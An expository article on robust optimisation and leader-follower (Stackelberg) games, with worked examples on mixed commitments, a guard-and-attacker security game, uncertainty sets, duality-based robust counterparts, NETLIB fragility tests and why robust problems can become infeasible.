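# Robust optimisation and robust commitment: why it matters that the follower responds after the uncertainty is revealed

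## Leaders, followers and unknown payoffs

Robust optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions when some of the numbers in a problem are uncertain. Its users define a set of values the numbers might take, without assigning probabilities to them, and look for a decision that works acceptably whichever values are true. Game theorists have since applied the same worst-case approach to Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes the commitment before choosing. The follower complicates the approach because he is a second decision-maker, who may know more when he moves than the leader did when committing.

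An optimisation problem consists of decision variables, an objective to maximise or minimise, and usually constraints that rule out some decisions. An investor, for instance, may want the highest expected return among portfolios that involve no borrowing and keep the chance of a loss below some limit. A decision that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and the best feasible decision is optimal. Both properties depend on the problem's parameters, the numbers that the decision-maker takes as given (here, the behaviour of the asset prices). Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, begin by observing that a small change in the parameters can leave a computed solution badly infeasible, far from optimal, or both. Most modelling nevertheless begins with a nominal program, the problem written with one assumed value for each parameter.

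### Moving first

In a 1934 book, now translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied a market in which one of two firms sets its output before the other. Salas (2024) derives the general formulas in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. For example, suppose that each unit earns its maker 12 minus the total output of the two firms. If both firms choose simultaneously, as in Cournot's model of 1838, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If firm 1 instead goes first and produces q, firm 2 does best by producing (12 − q)/2. Firm 1 can work this out beforehand, so it expects to earn (12 − q)/2 per unit and q(12 − q)/2 in total, which is greatest at q = 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, so firm 1, the leader, earns 18 and firm 2, the follower, earns 9.

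Firm 2's quantity is its best response, meaning a strategy that maximises the follower's own payoff given the leader's commitment and the payoff parameters. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, write the set of best responses as BR(r, u), where r is the leader's strategy and u is the follower's payoff function. The best response to the same r can change with u, and most of what follows depends on this. Optimisation researchers call the leader's task a bilevel problem because one of its constraints, that the follower's choice be optimal for the follower, is itself an optimisation problem.

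Firm 1's commitment has to be binding. Once firm 2 has chosen to produce 3 units, firm 1 would rather produce 4.5 than 6, and if firm 2 had foreseen that change, it would not have chosen 3.

A leader can also commit to a probability distribution over actions (a mixed strategy) instead of a single action (a pure strategy). *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show how the leader gains from this. The leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. The follower gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 1 from Up and Left, 3 from Up and Right, 0 from Down and Left, and 2 from Down and Right. Up is always better for the leader than Down, so without commitment the players choose Up and Left, and she gets 1. If she commits to Down, the follower answers Right and she gets 2. If she commits to Down with probability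 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, Right is still slightly better for the follower, and her expected payoff rises to 2.49. As the probability of Down falls towards one half, her expected payoff approaches 2.5.

It matters that the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn. A leader who tosses a coin and then announces the resulting action has only chosen a pure commitment at random, and her payoff from that in Conitzer's game can never exceed 2.

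### When the follower does not care

At exactly one half each, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, but the leader gets 2.5 from Right and 0.5 from Left. Her problem has no definite answer until we specify which one he plays. Under the optimistic (or strong) rule, he picks the best response that is best for the leader, and under the pessimistic (or weak) rule, he picks the one that is worst for her. *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (Leitmann, 1978) is an early source for the pessimistic rule. There, the leader looks for a cost that she will not exceed whichever best response the follower chooses.

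Most of the computational literature uses the optimistic rule, largely for convenience. With pessimistic ties, the leader in Conitzer's game can get as close to 2.5 as she likes but cannot reach it, so no commitment is optimal. Salas gives a simpler example. The leader chooses a number x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. For any negative x, the follower chooses y = 0, so the leader's objective is |x|, which she can bring as close to 0 as she likes. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent. With optimistic ties he chooses y = 0 and the leader's objective is 0. With pessimistic ties he chooses y = 1 and her objective is 1, so she would have done better with a slightly negative x.

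*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that in finite games, outside a set of exceptional payoffs, the leader's best value is the same whether ties are broken in her favour (the optimistic rule) or against her (the pessimistic rule), though under the pessimistic rule it is usually reached only as a limit. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) drew both players' payoffs at random from continuous distributions and proved that, with probability one, the leader's best commitment under the optimistic rule is unique and is either pure, with no other best response for the follower that would hurt her, or mixed, with at least one such response. So when the leader gains by randomising, her optimal commitment generally leaves the follower indifferent between the response she wants and one that hurts her. She can make him strictly prefer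 the response she wants by changing her commitment slightly, losing almost nothing, provided she knows which commitments make him indifferent.

### One guard, two sites

Security planning is the best-known use of these ideas. A defender commits to a random patrol schedule, and an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes such systems at Los Angeles airport and in the scheduling of US air marshals. In the paper's general model, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard covers it. Covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

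The smallest interesting case has one guard and two sites. The leader posts the guard at site 1 with probability p and at site 2 otherwise. The attacker learns p, but not which site is guarded, and then attacks one site.

| Site attacked | Leader's loss, no guard there | Attacker's gain, no guard there | Either player's payoff, guard there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 6 | a | 0 |
| Site 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

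The leader knows her own losses and what site 2 is worth to the attacker. She knows only that a, the value of site 1 to the attacker, lies between 2 and 6. Her best guess, the nominal value, is 4. The attacker's gains need not mirror the leader's losses because, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, an attacker may also care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value.

An attack on site 1 succeeds when the guard is at site 2, which happens with probability 1 − p, so on average the attacker gains a(1 − p) and the leader loses 6(1 − p). An attack on site 2 succeeds with probability p, so on average he gains 4p and she loses 2p.

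Suppose a were certain to be 4. Conitzer describes a method for finding the leader's best commitment that works for any finite game of this type. For each possible reply by the follower, the method finds the leader's best commitment among those to which that reply is a best response. It then keeps the best of these commitments. Here there are two replies to check.

Suppose first that the leader wants the attacker to choose site 1. That is a best response if 4(1 − p) ≥ 4p, which means p ≤ 0.5. The leader's loss of 6(1 − p) falls as p rises, so she chooses the largest allowed value, p = 0.5, and loses 3.

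The attacker chooses site 2 only if 4p ≥ 4(1 − p), which means p ≥ 0.5. Her loss is then 2p, which grows with p, so she again picks p = 0.5 and loses 1.

The smaller loss is 1, so the solution of the nominal game is p = 0.5 with an attack on site 2. Without randomising, the leader would lose more: 2 if the guard always stood at site 1, leaving site 2 open, and 6 if the guard always stood at site 2.

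At p = 0.5, however, the attacker is indifferent, because each site brings him 2. The leader's loss is 1 only under the optimistic rule, and rises to 3 if ties are broken pessimistically. The guard game is therefore of the mixed and unstable kind that Bulinski and colleagues describe. This matters little while a is known to be 4, because the leader can post the guard at site 1 with probability 0.51. That makes site 2 strictly better for the attacker and raises the leader's loss only from 1 to 1.02.

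### A range in place of a number

The leader does not know that a is 4. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the follower can respond knowing only the commitment and his own payoffs, whereas the leader must know the follower's payoffs to predict his response. In practice she seldom knows them exactly. In *A Survey on Bilevel Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt call this data uncertainty. They distinguish it from decision uncertainty, in which a player is unsure how the other will act even when all the data are known, for example because a follower may accept a reply that is good enough rather than optimal.

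The interval [2, 6] is the leader's uncertainty set, the set of values of a that she wants to guard against, with no probabilities attached. With many parameters, the set can have a more complex shape. The survey by Bertsimas and colleagues includes ellipsoids around an estimate, and sets in which every parameter may deviate from its estimate but the total deviation is limited. A larger set gives more protection but usually a worse objective value.

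The main alternative is to average, as in a Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a game in which the follower's payoffs depend on a type drawn from a probability distribution, and the leader maximises her expected payoff over that distribution. The same commitment can look very different under the two approaches. Suppose that a is 4 with probability 0.95 and 6 with probability 0.05. At p = 0.5 and with optimistic ties, the leader loses 1 in the likely case and 3 in the unlikely one, so she loses 1.1 on average, and no other p has a lower average loss. If the chance of a = 6 rises to one half, the average loss at p = 0.5 becomes 2. The worst-case loss at p = 0.5 is 3 both times, because it depends only on which values of a are possible and not on how likely they are.

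Bertsimas and colleagues give two reasons for working with sets rather than probabilities. Often nobody has a trustworthy distribution, and the set-based problem may be far easier to solve. Their portfolio example traded off expected return against the chance of a loss, using 300 monthly returns on ten assets. Solving eight versions of the exact probabilistic problem took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took a little under ten minutes. When they randomly changed the returns by up to 2 per cent, at least one of the robust approaches always did better than the probabilistic solution. This was a single random trial, though they report that such results are typical. The first reason is the relevant one for the guard game, because a planner may be able to justify a range for what an attacker would gain at site 1 but not the probabilities within that range.

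Suppose the leader commits to the nominal solution, p = 0.5, but the true value of a is 6. The attacker expects 6 × 0.5 = 3 from site 1 and 4 × 0.5 = 2 from site 2, so there is no longer a tie for him to break in the leader's favour. He attacks site 1, and the leader loses 6 × 0.5 = 3, three times what she had planned for.

A smaller error is enough. At p = 0.5 the attacker switches to site 1 as soon as a exceeds 4, so the leader loses 3 throughout the upper half of the interval. Raising p to 0.51 as a precaution keeps him at site 2 only while a stays below about 4.16; at a = 6 he attacks site 1 and she loses 2.94. Errors in the other direction do less harm. If a is really 2, the attacker goes to site 2 as planned and the leader loses 1, when she could have reduced her loss to 2/3 had she known a.

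The nominal calculation went wrong only in the best-response constraint 4p ≥ a(1 − p), where the leader had set a = 4. The standard approach in robust optimisation is to require a constraint with an uncertain number in it to hold for every value in the uncertainty set. This approach was developed for problems with one decision-maker. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) describes the classic case, in which the decision is made before the uncertainty resolves. In the guard game, however, the constraint describes the attacker's choice. Must the attacker prefer site 2 for every a between 2 and 6, or is it enough to limit the leader's loss for every such a, whichever site he prefers? And who still has a choice to make once a has taken its value?

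## What classic robust optimisation requires

In classic robust optimisation, the decision-maker fixes every decision variable before the parameters take their values, and nobody has a choice left afterwards. This is why later authors also call the method static. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, lists fixing the variables in advance as the first of three assumptions. The second is that the decision-maker is fully responsible for the consequences if the parameters fall in the uncertainty set, and not responsible at all if they fall outside it. The third is that the constraints are hard, so even a small violation is unacceptable while the parameters are in the set. Nemirovski warns that none of these assumptions holds automatically, and the later lectures relax them.

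Factories often face hard constraints. Delage, in *A short introduction to robust optimization*, imagines a company that makes drugs from an active agent it extracts from two raw materials. The company cannot use more of the agent than it has extracted. At the nominal yields, its best plan is to buy 438 kg of the richer material, use all of the agent and earn $8,820. If the yield is 2 per cent lower, it cannot carry out the plan. Even if it can cut production to match, its profit falls by 22 per cent to $6,889. If the company instead plans for yield errors of 2 per cent in the richer material and 0.5 per cent in the poorer one, it buys 878 kg of the poorer material and is guaranteed $8,295.

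Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) call a decision robust feasible if it satisfies every constraint for every parameter value in the uncertainty set. A robust optimal decision has the best worst-case objective among the robust feasible ones. The problem of finding it is the robust counterpart of the nominal program. For a decision x, a parameter vector u and an uncertainty set U, the robust counterpart of a minimisation problem is:

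minimise over x the largest value of f(x, u) for u in U, subject to gᵢ(x, u) ≤ 0 for every i and every u in U.

A single x has to work for every u. Nemirovski notes that the three assumptions determine what "feasible" must mean but leave some choice in how to treat the objective, and that taking its worst value is consistent with the rest of the approach. An uncertain objective needs no separate theory, because we can add a variable t and a constraint f(x, u) ≤ t for every u in U, and then minimise t, which is not uncertain. From here on, we therefore consider only uncertainty in the constraints.

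### Three sets for the same problem

Suppose that a producer makes x₁ units of one good and x₂ of another and wants the largest total output. She has 12 units of a resource, of which each unit of good 1 uses a₁ and each unit of good 2 uses a₂:

maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 12, with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

Each coefficient lies between 1 and 3, with a nominal value of 2. The nominal program therefore allows a total output of 6, split between the goods in any way. If both coefficients turn out to be 3, that output needs 18 units of the resource.

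If the producer guards against every combination of values, her uncertainty set is a square (a box, in higher dimensions). Since she cannot make negative amounts, she needs the most when both coefficients equal 3. The infinitely many constraints therefore reduce to 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12, and her best output is 4, a third less than the nominal output.

Worst-case reasoning of this kind is older than robust optimisation. Delage traces it to Abraham Wald's maximin rule of 1945, which was influenced by zero-sum game theory. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, applied it to the constraints of an optimisation problem, defining the feasible region by set containment instead of inequalities. In Soyster's model, each activity has a column of coefficients, one for each resource it uses, and the column can lie anywhere in a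 given convex set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, recall Soyster's main result, that the robust problem is an ordinary linear program with every coefficient at its largest possible value. They consider this extremely conservative. According to Nemirovski, other researchers ignored the idea until about 1997.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski revived robust optimisation by describing the uncertainty row by row. A row contains the coefficients of one constraint, and a set of possible rows can exclude cases in which all the coefficients take their worst values at once. They preferred ellipsoids and intersections of ellipsoids. Laurent El Ghaoui worked on robust solutions in the same years, with Lebret on least-squares problems (1997) and with Oustry and Lebret on semidefinite programs (1998), which have constraints on the eigenvalues of matrices. In *The Price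 of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) instead set a limit, Γ, on the number of coefficients that may deviate from their nominal values. Such sets are now known as budgeted uncertainty sets.

To compare the sets, we write each coefficient as aᵢ = 2 + zᵢ, where zᵢ is its deviation from the nominal value. The producer needs 2x₁ + 2x₂ + z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ units of the resource. Only the last two terms are uncertain, so she has to leave room for their largest possible sum.

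| Deviations guarded against | Room needed beyond 2x₁ + 2x₂ | Best total output |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal program) | 0 | 6 |
| Budget Γ = 1: \|z₁\| + \|z₂\| ≤ 1 | the larger of x₁ and x₂ | 4.8 |
| Ellipsoid (here a disc): z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1 | √(x₁² + x₂²) | 4.43 |
| Box: \|z₁\| ≤ 1 and \|z₂\| ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 4 |

With a budget of 1, the worst case is a full deviation in the coefficient of whichever good she makes more of. She must therefore satisfy both 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12. Adding the two gives 5(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 24, so her output is at most 4.8, which she reaches by making 2.4 of each good. This even split is the only optimal plan, because a single deviation reduces output more when production is concentrated on one good. An even split is also best under the disc, whereas she is indifferent between splits under the nominal program and the box.

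If both coefficients turn out to be 3, the plan (2.4, 2.4) needs 14.4 units and fails. That case lies outside the budgeted set, so under the second assumption the failure does not count against her. Whether she can really disregard that case depends on her circumstances and cannot be calculated.

The same forms hold for any number of uncertain coefficients. A box adds the sum of the absolute values of the uncertain terms to the nominal left-hand side. An ellipsoid of radius Ω adds Ω times the square root of the sum of their squares, because a linear function on a ball is largest in the direction of its coefficient vector. A whole-number budget Γ adds the sum of the Γ largest absolute values.

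### Removing the infinitely many constraints

In a larger problem we cannot find the worst case by inspection. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, give a three-step derivation for a single linear constraint whose uncertainty set is a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Write the constraint as

(a + Pz)ᵀx ≤ d for every z with Dz + q ≥ 0.

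The vector a holds the nominal coefficients, and the matrix P converts the deviations z into changes in those coefficients. D and q specify the inequalities that define the set.

**Worst case.** The constraint holds for every z if it holds for the worst z, so it is equivalent to

aᵀx + max { (Pᵀx)ᵀz : Dz + q ≥ 0 } ≤ d.

There is now only one constraint, but it contains its own optimisation problem. This resembles a bilevel problem, except that in a bilevel problem the leader cares which response the follower picks, whereas here only the value of the maximum matters.

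**Duality.** Every linear maximisation problem has a dual, a related minimisation problem, and if either has an optimal solution then their optimal values are equal. We can therefore replace the maximum by

min { qᵀw : Dᵀw = −Pᵀx, w ≥ 0 }.

The entries of w are weights on the inequalities that define the set. Since w and Dz + q are both non-negative, wᵀ(Dz + q) is too, so (Pᵀx)ᵀz = −wᵀDz ≤ qᵀw. Each permitted w therefore gives an upper bound on the uncertain part of the constraint. By duality, the lowest of these bounds is exact.

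**Dropping the minimum.** If some w gives a bound that is low enough, then the lowest bound is low enough too, so there is no need to compute the minimum. The decision x is robust feasible exactly when there is some w such that

aᵀx + qᵀw ≤ d, Dᵀw = −Pᵀx, w ≥ 0.

These are finitely many linear conditions on x and w, so the robust counterpart of a linear program is also a linear program. We could not have dropped the maximum in the same way after the first step, because a constraint that holds for one z may fail for another.

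One of the four inequalities defining the producer's budgeted set is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. For her plan (2.4, 2.4), the weight on this inequality is 2.4. Multiplying the inequality by that weight gives 2.4z₁ + 2.4z₂ ≤ 2.4, so she needs at most 9.6 + 2.4 = 12 units whatever the deviations. This proves that the plan is robust feasible, and a solver finds the plan and the weight together.

For ellipsoids, the three steps are the same but need a more general form of duality. The result is a conic quadratic program, in which constraints may contain the Euclidean length of a vector. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that solving one takes about as much computation as solving a linear program of similar size. Robust problems are harder to solve outside linear programming. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) note in *Robust optimization* that for quadratic constraints, even a box can make the robust counterpart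 NP-hard.

When no reformulation is available, Gorissen and colleagues recommend an adversarial approach, which solves the problem for a few parameter values, searches the uncertainty set for a value that makes the solution infeasible, adds that value and solves again. In the producer's problem with Γ = 1, suppose the solver starts from the nominal values and returns (6, 0). This plan is infeasible at a = (3, 2), so we add 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12. The solver now returns (0, 6), which is infeasible at a = (2, 3). Once we add 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12, it returns (2.4, 2.4), which is feasible for every value in the set.

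### Filling in the set and separating the constraints

The budgeted set in the table allows both coefficients to deviate at once, for instance by one half each. Taken literally, "at most one coefficient deviates" describes a smaller set, a cross on which z₁ or z₂ is zero. The two sets give the same robust counterpart because the table's set is the convex hull of the cross, the smallest convex set that contains it.

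The proof, which Nemirovski gives for linear constraints in general, is an average. Suppose that x satisfies the constraint at several points (aʲ, bʲ) of the uncertainty set, so that (aʲ)ᵀx ≤ bʲ for each j. Any point of the convex hull is a weighted average of such points, with weights λⱼ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them gives

Σ λⱼ(aʲ)ᵀx ≤ Σ λⱼbʲ,

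which is the constraint at the averaged point. Enlarging a set to its convex hull therefore never rules out a decision that was robust feasible before, and shrinking it to the points that generate the hull never lets a new one in. For a box we would only need to check the corners, though with 27 uncertain coefficients it already has over 134 million of them. The three-step derivation avoids listing them.

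The averaging works because the constraint is linear in the parameters and the same x appears in every inequality. In a game, a follower may respond differently at different points, and then the convex-hull rule can fail.

The other rule concerns problems with several uncertain constraints. Nemirovski's example has two requirements, x₁ ≥ u₁ and x₂ ≥ u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. For instance, x₁ and x₂ could be the stocks of two depots, and u₁ and u₂ the local demands they must cover. Either demand could be 1, so each depot needs a stock of 1. The robust counterpart therefore requires a total stock of 2, although total demand never exceeds 1. It would require the same if the two demands were unrelated and could both be 1.

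Whenever the decision-maker fixes everything in advance, we can treat each constraint separately. A decision is robust feasible if it satisfies every constraint at every u in U, so we can check one constraint at a time over all of U. Constraint i involves only its own data, so it depends on U only through Uᵢ, the set of values those data can take. Replacing U by all combinations of values from U₁, U₂ and so on therefore doesn't change which decisions are robust feasible.

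Nemirovski admits that the conclusion seems counter-intuitive. Knowing that high demand at one depot means low demand at the other seems useful, and it is useful if someone can ship goods between the depots after seeing the demand. More generally, such knowledge helps whenever some decisions can wait until the uncertainty is revealed.

### How much protection to buy

The choice of uncertainty set can change the recommended decision completely. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski divide one dollar among 150 shares. Expected returns rise steadily from 15.03 per cent for share 1 to 20 per cent for share 150, but the possible deviation rises much faster, from 2.4 to 29 percentage points. Delage uses the same figures for a budgeted set in which at most four shares deviate.

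| Uncertainty set | Portfolio | Expected return | Lowest return within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything in share 150 | 20% | 20% |
| Box | Everything in share 1 | 15.03% | 12.67% |
| Ellipsoid | The same amount in every share | 17.5% | 15% |
| Budget Γ = 4 | Spread unequally | 18.62% | 17.38% |

The figures in the last column cannot be used to rank the portfolios, because each refers to a different set. The box is the most cautious of the sets, yet it leads the investor to put all the money in one share. Diversifying gains nothing when every share can have its worst return at once, so the investor picks the share with the best worst case. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski dismiss this policy as too conservative to be of interest.

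They then simulated the ellipsoidal portfolio. Each share independently returned either its highest or its lowest possible value, with equal probability. In 3,600 trials the portfolio never earned less than 11 per cent, while putting everything in share 150 would lose 9 per cent half the time. But 11 per cent is below the 15 per cent that the ellipsoid supposedly guarantees. The ellipsoid contains none of the combinations of returns that could occur in the simulation. A combination is inside the ellipsoid only if the shares' deviations, each measured as a fraction of the largest possible deviation, have squares that add up to no more than 2.25. In the simulation every share deviates fully, so the squares always add up to 150.

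The ellipsoid is still useful because the investor cares only about the portfolio's total return, in which most of the deviations cancel out. Guarding against this ellipsoid is equivalent to subtracting 1.5 standard deviations from the expected total. If the investor subtracts 6 instead, the probability that the return falls below the resulting figure is less than one in ten million, even though the larger ellipsoid still contains no combination that could occur. An uncertainty set can therefore be a way of choosing a safety margin, and the parameters need not lie in it. This works only if the errors are independent or nearly so, and if only their combined effect on the constraint matters.

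### The NETLIB test

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how much uncertainty matters in practice when nobody guards against it, using 90 linear programs from NETLIB. Software developers use this collection as a benchmark, and it consists mostly of real applications.

The files do not record which numbers are uncertain, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess. They treated a coefficient such as 8.598819 as a measurement, accurate to three or four digits at best. They treated coefficients equal to fractions with denominators up to 100 as exact, since a coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the model. They also left all equations unchanged. An equation with uncertain coefficients can seldom hold for all their possible values, so perturbing the equations might have left some robust counterparts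 with no solution.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved each nominal program with CPLEX and then randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the 90 programs, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its right-hand side. In about half of those, the violation was over 100 per cent, and in one program, PILOT4, it reached 210,000 per cent. With changes of up to 1 per cent, 27 programs had nominal solutions that they classed as bad.

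One constraint of PILOT4 shows how such small errors cause such large violations. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the nominal solution, one term contributes about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required amount. If every uncertain coefficient is off by 0.1 per cent in the harmful direction, the sum falls by about 105, which Nemirovski reports as a violation of 450 per cent. Random errors of up to 0.1 per cent are less extreme, but they still violate the constraint half the time, and in 18 per cent of cases the violation exceeds 150 per cent.

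These percentages can mislead because they compare the violation with the right-hand side. A shortfall of 105 is more than four times the required 23.4 but only 0.1 per cent of the large quantities on which it depends. The nominal plan is useless if the constraint describes a physical balance that cannot fail, but it may be perfectly good if the operators can make up a 0.1 per cent shortfall from stock. The study shows that the nominal solutions are fragile under the hard-constraint assumption, but we cannot tell from the data files which programs meet that assumption.

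Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved the robust counterparts of the fragile programs with both box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, and the results were close. Guarding against errors of 0.1 per cent never worsened the objective by more than 1 per cent. So these programs had other solutions that were almost as good as the nominal one and much less sensitive to errors, but a solver working with the nominal data does not take that sensitivity into account.

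Robustness sacrifices more performance in their antenna example. An engineer combines 40 ring-shaped elements, weighting each one so that the antenna is sensitive in a narrow range of directions and as insensitive as possible elsewhere. The nominal design limits the unwanted sensitivity to 0.018, on a scale where the wanted sensitivity is about 1. But engineers cannot set the weights exactly, and an error in a weight has the same effect as an error in the coefficient that multiplies it. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the nominal design's unwanted sensitivity ranged from 97 to 536 in 100 trials. A design robust against an ellipsoid of errors kept the unwanted sensitivity below 0.066, and one robust against a box of errors kept it below 0.11.

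On paper, the ellipsoidal design is more than three times worse than the nominal one, but the nominal figure of 0.018 was never attainable with real components. The producer's loss is more real, because if her coefficients are in fact 2, she gives up a third of the output she could have had by guarding against the box. For some problems, no decision satisfies the constraints for every value in the set.

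## Why a robust optimisation problem can have no solution

Each value in the uncertainty set has its own set of feasible decisions. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, define the robust feasible decisions as the intersection of these sets. Enlarging the uncertainty set can only shrink the intersection, which may be empty even if none of the individual sets is. *A biobjective approach to robustness based on location planning* (2016) notes that the intersection is often empty.

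Sometimes a robust problem has no solution because the uncertainty set is too large for any decision to satisfy every constraint. The cause can also be an equation that contains an uncertain parameter, or a way of writing the constraints that made no difference while the parameters were certain. A problem with one decision variable illustrates the effect of the formulation. We maximise x ≥ 0 when a parameter ζ lies between 1 and 2 and has the nominal value 1.5.

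| Constraint | Best x in the nominal program | Best x in the robust counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| ζx ≤ 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| ζx + s = 1, with s ≥ 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| ζx = 1 | 2/3 | No solution |

The three nominal programs have the same answer. In the robust counterpart of the inequality, the worst value of ζ is 2, so x can be at most 1/2. In the second row, ζ = 1 gives x + s = 1 and ζ = 2 gives 2x + s = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x = 0, and so s = 1. In the last row, ζ = 1 requires x = 1 and ζ = 2 requires x = 1/2, so no x satisfies both.

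### Demands that no decision can meet

The producer with 12 units of a resource could guarantee a total output of 4 when each coefficient could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Suppose she has signed a contract to deliver 5. The nominal program is still feasible, since it allows an output of 6, but the robust counterpart has no solution. If both coefficients are 3, 5 units of output would require 15 units of the resource, so she could not fulfil the contract even if she had known the coefficients in advance.

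A shopkeeper with 5 units in stock has a different problem. She must order q more units before she knows the demand, which will be between 4 and 8. She must meet all of the demand, and she has room for only 3 leftover units at the end of the day. A demand of 8 means that she has to order at least 3, while a demand of 4 means that she can order at most 2. No single order therefore works for every possible demand, although she could always choose one that works if she ordered after seeing the demand. Waiting would not help the producer.

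Even small errors can cause such conflicts. Roos and den Hertog (2017), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, also used the NETLIB collection and let the right-hand sides of the inequalities vary by up to 1 per cent. Of the 61 problems they analysed, 5 had no robust solution. When they varied the coefficients on the left instead, 5 of 46 problems had none.

### Equations with uncertain parameters

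An equation can have no robust solution even when the uncertainty set is small. The constraint ζx = 1 has none for ζ between 1.49 and 1.51, because each value of ζ requires a different x. Replacing the equation with the inequalities ζx ≤ 1 and ζx ≥ 1 does not help, because over the original interval they require both x ≤ 1/2 and x ≥ 1. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, makes the same point with the equation x + a = 1, which no fixed x can satisfy for more than one value of a.

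With several variables, an uncertain equation may still have a solution. In the notation of the last section, suppose that

(a + Pz)ᵀx = d

has to hold for every z in a set that extends in all directions around z = 0. Setting z = 0 gives aᵀx = d. The rest, (Pᵀx)ᵀz, must then be zero for every z, which is possible only if Pᵀx = 0. The decision therefore has to make the uncertain terms cancel exactly. In their book with El Ghaoui, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use the equation (4 + ζ)x₁ + (5 − ζ)x₂ = 9, which x₁ = x₂ = 1 satisfies for every ζ. If the two coefficients had separate errors, both variables would have to be 0 and the equation would have no solution.

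Gorissen and colleagues advise modellers to avoid uncertain equations as far as possible. An inequality often describes the real requirement better. In a transport problem, for example, we can require shipments either to equal demand or to be at least as large. Both requirements lead to the same cheapest plan when demand is known, because that plan ships nothing unnecessary, but when demand is uncertain, shipments fixed in advance cannot equal every possible demand. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider it unwise to forbid a surplus when demand must be met.

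### Rewriting that changes the problem

The variable s in the table is a slack variable, which modellers add to turn an inequality into an equation. It measures how much of the limit is unused. For known ζ, the inequality ζx ≤ 1 holds exactly when there is some s ≥ 0 with ζx + s = 1. At x = 1/2, s must be 1/2 if ζ = 1 and 0 if ζ = 2.

The robust version of the inequality therefore means that for every ζ there is a suitable s. But static robust optimisation fixes all variables in advance, so once s is a variable of the model, the robust counterpart requires a single s that suits every ζ. Nobody in the underlying problem has to choose s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe it as a certificate that the inequality holds, and argue that it should be allowed to depend on the data.

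Their own example loses all its solutions in this way. For non-negative x₁ and x₂, consider

(1 + ζ)x₁ + (2 + ζ)x₂ ≤ 4 − ζ for every ζ between −ρ and ρ.

The decision x₁ = x₂ = 1 satisfies this as long as ρ is at most 1/3. If we add a fixed slack variable, the left and right sides must be equal for every ζ, so the terms containing ζ must match. This requires x₁ + x₂ = −1, which is impossible, so the version with the slack variable is infeasible for every positive ρ.

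Adding slack variables is safe once the uncertainty has been removed. For example, the worst case of "ζx ≤ 1 for every ζ" is 2x ≤ 1, which a solver can rewrite as 2x + s = 1. It is therefore best to form the robust counterpart first and add slack variables afterwards.

Gorissen and colleagues show that modellers can also cause trouble by spreading the uncertainty in one constraint over several. They consider

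|x₁ − ζ| + |x₂ − ζ| ≤ 2 for every ζ between −1 and 1.

The robust feasible decisions are the pairs (θ, −θ) with θ between −1 and 1. The usual way to remove absolute values is to introduce y₁ and y₂, require each yᵢ to be at least xᵢ − ζ and at least ζ − xᵢ, and limit y₁ + y₂ to 2. But a fixed y₁ must be at least the largest distance between x₁ and any ζ, which is 1 + |x₁|, and likewise for y₂. Their sum is then at least 2 + |x₁| + |x₂|, so only (0, 0) remains feasible. The rewritten constraints add the two largest distances even when x₁ and x₂ lie on opposite sides of zero and no single ζ produces both.

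We can avoid this by writing out the four combinations of signs, ±(x₁ − ζ) ± (x₂ − ζ) ≤ 2, and requiring each to hold for every ζ. This is exact, but n absolute values need 2ⁿ constraints, so the problem grows quickly. Some other standard rewritings are safe. For instance, modellers can replace a product of two yes-or-no variables with a new variable, because the constraints that define it contain no uncertain parameters.

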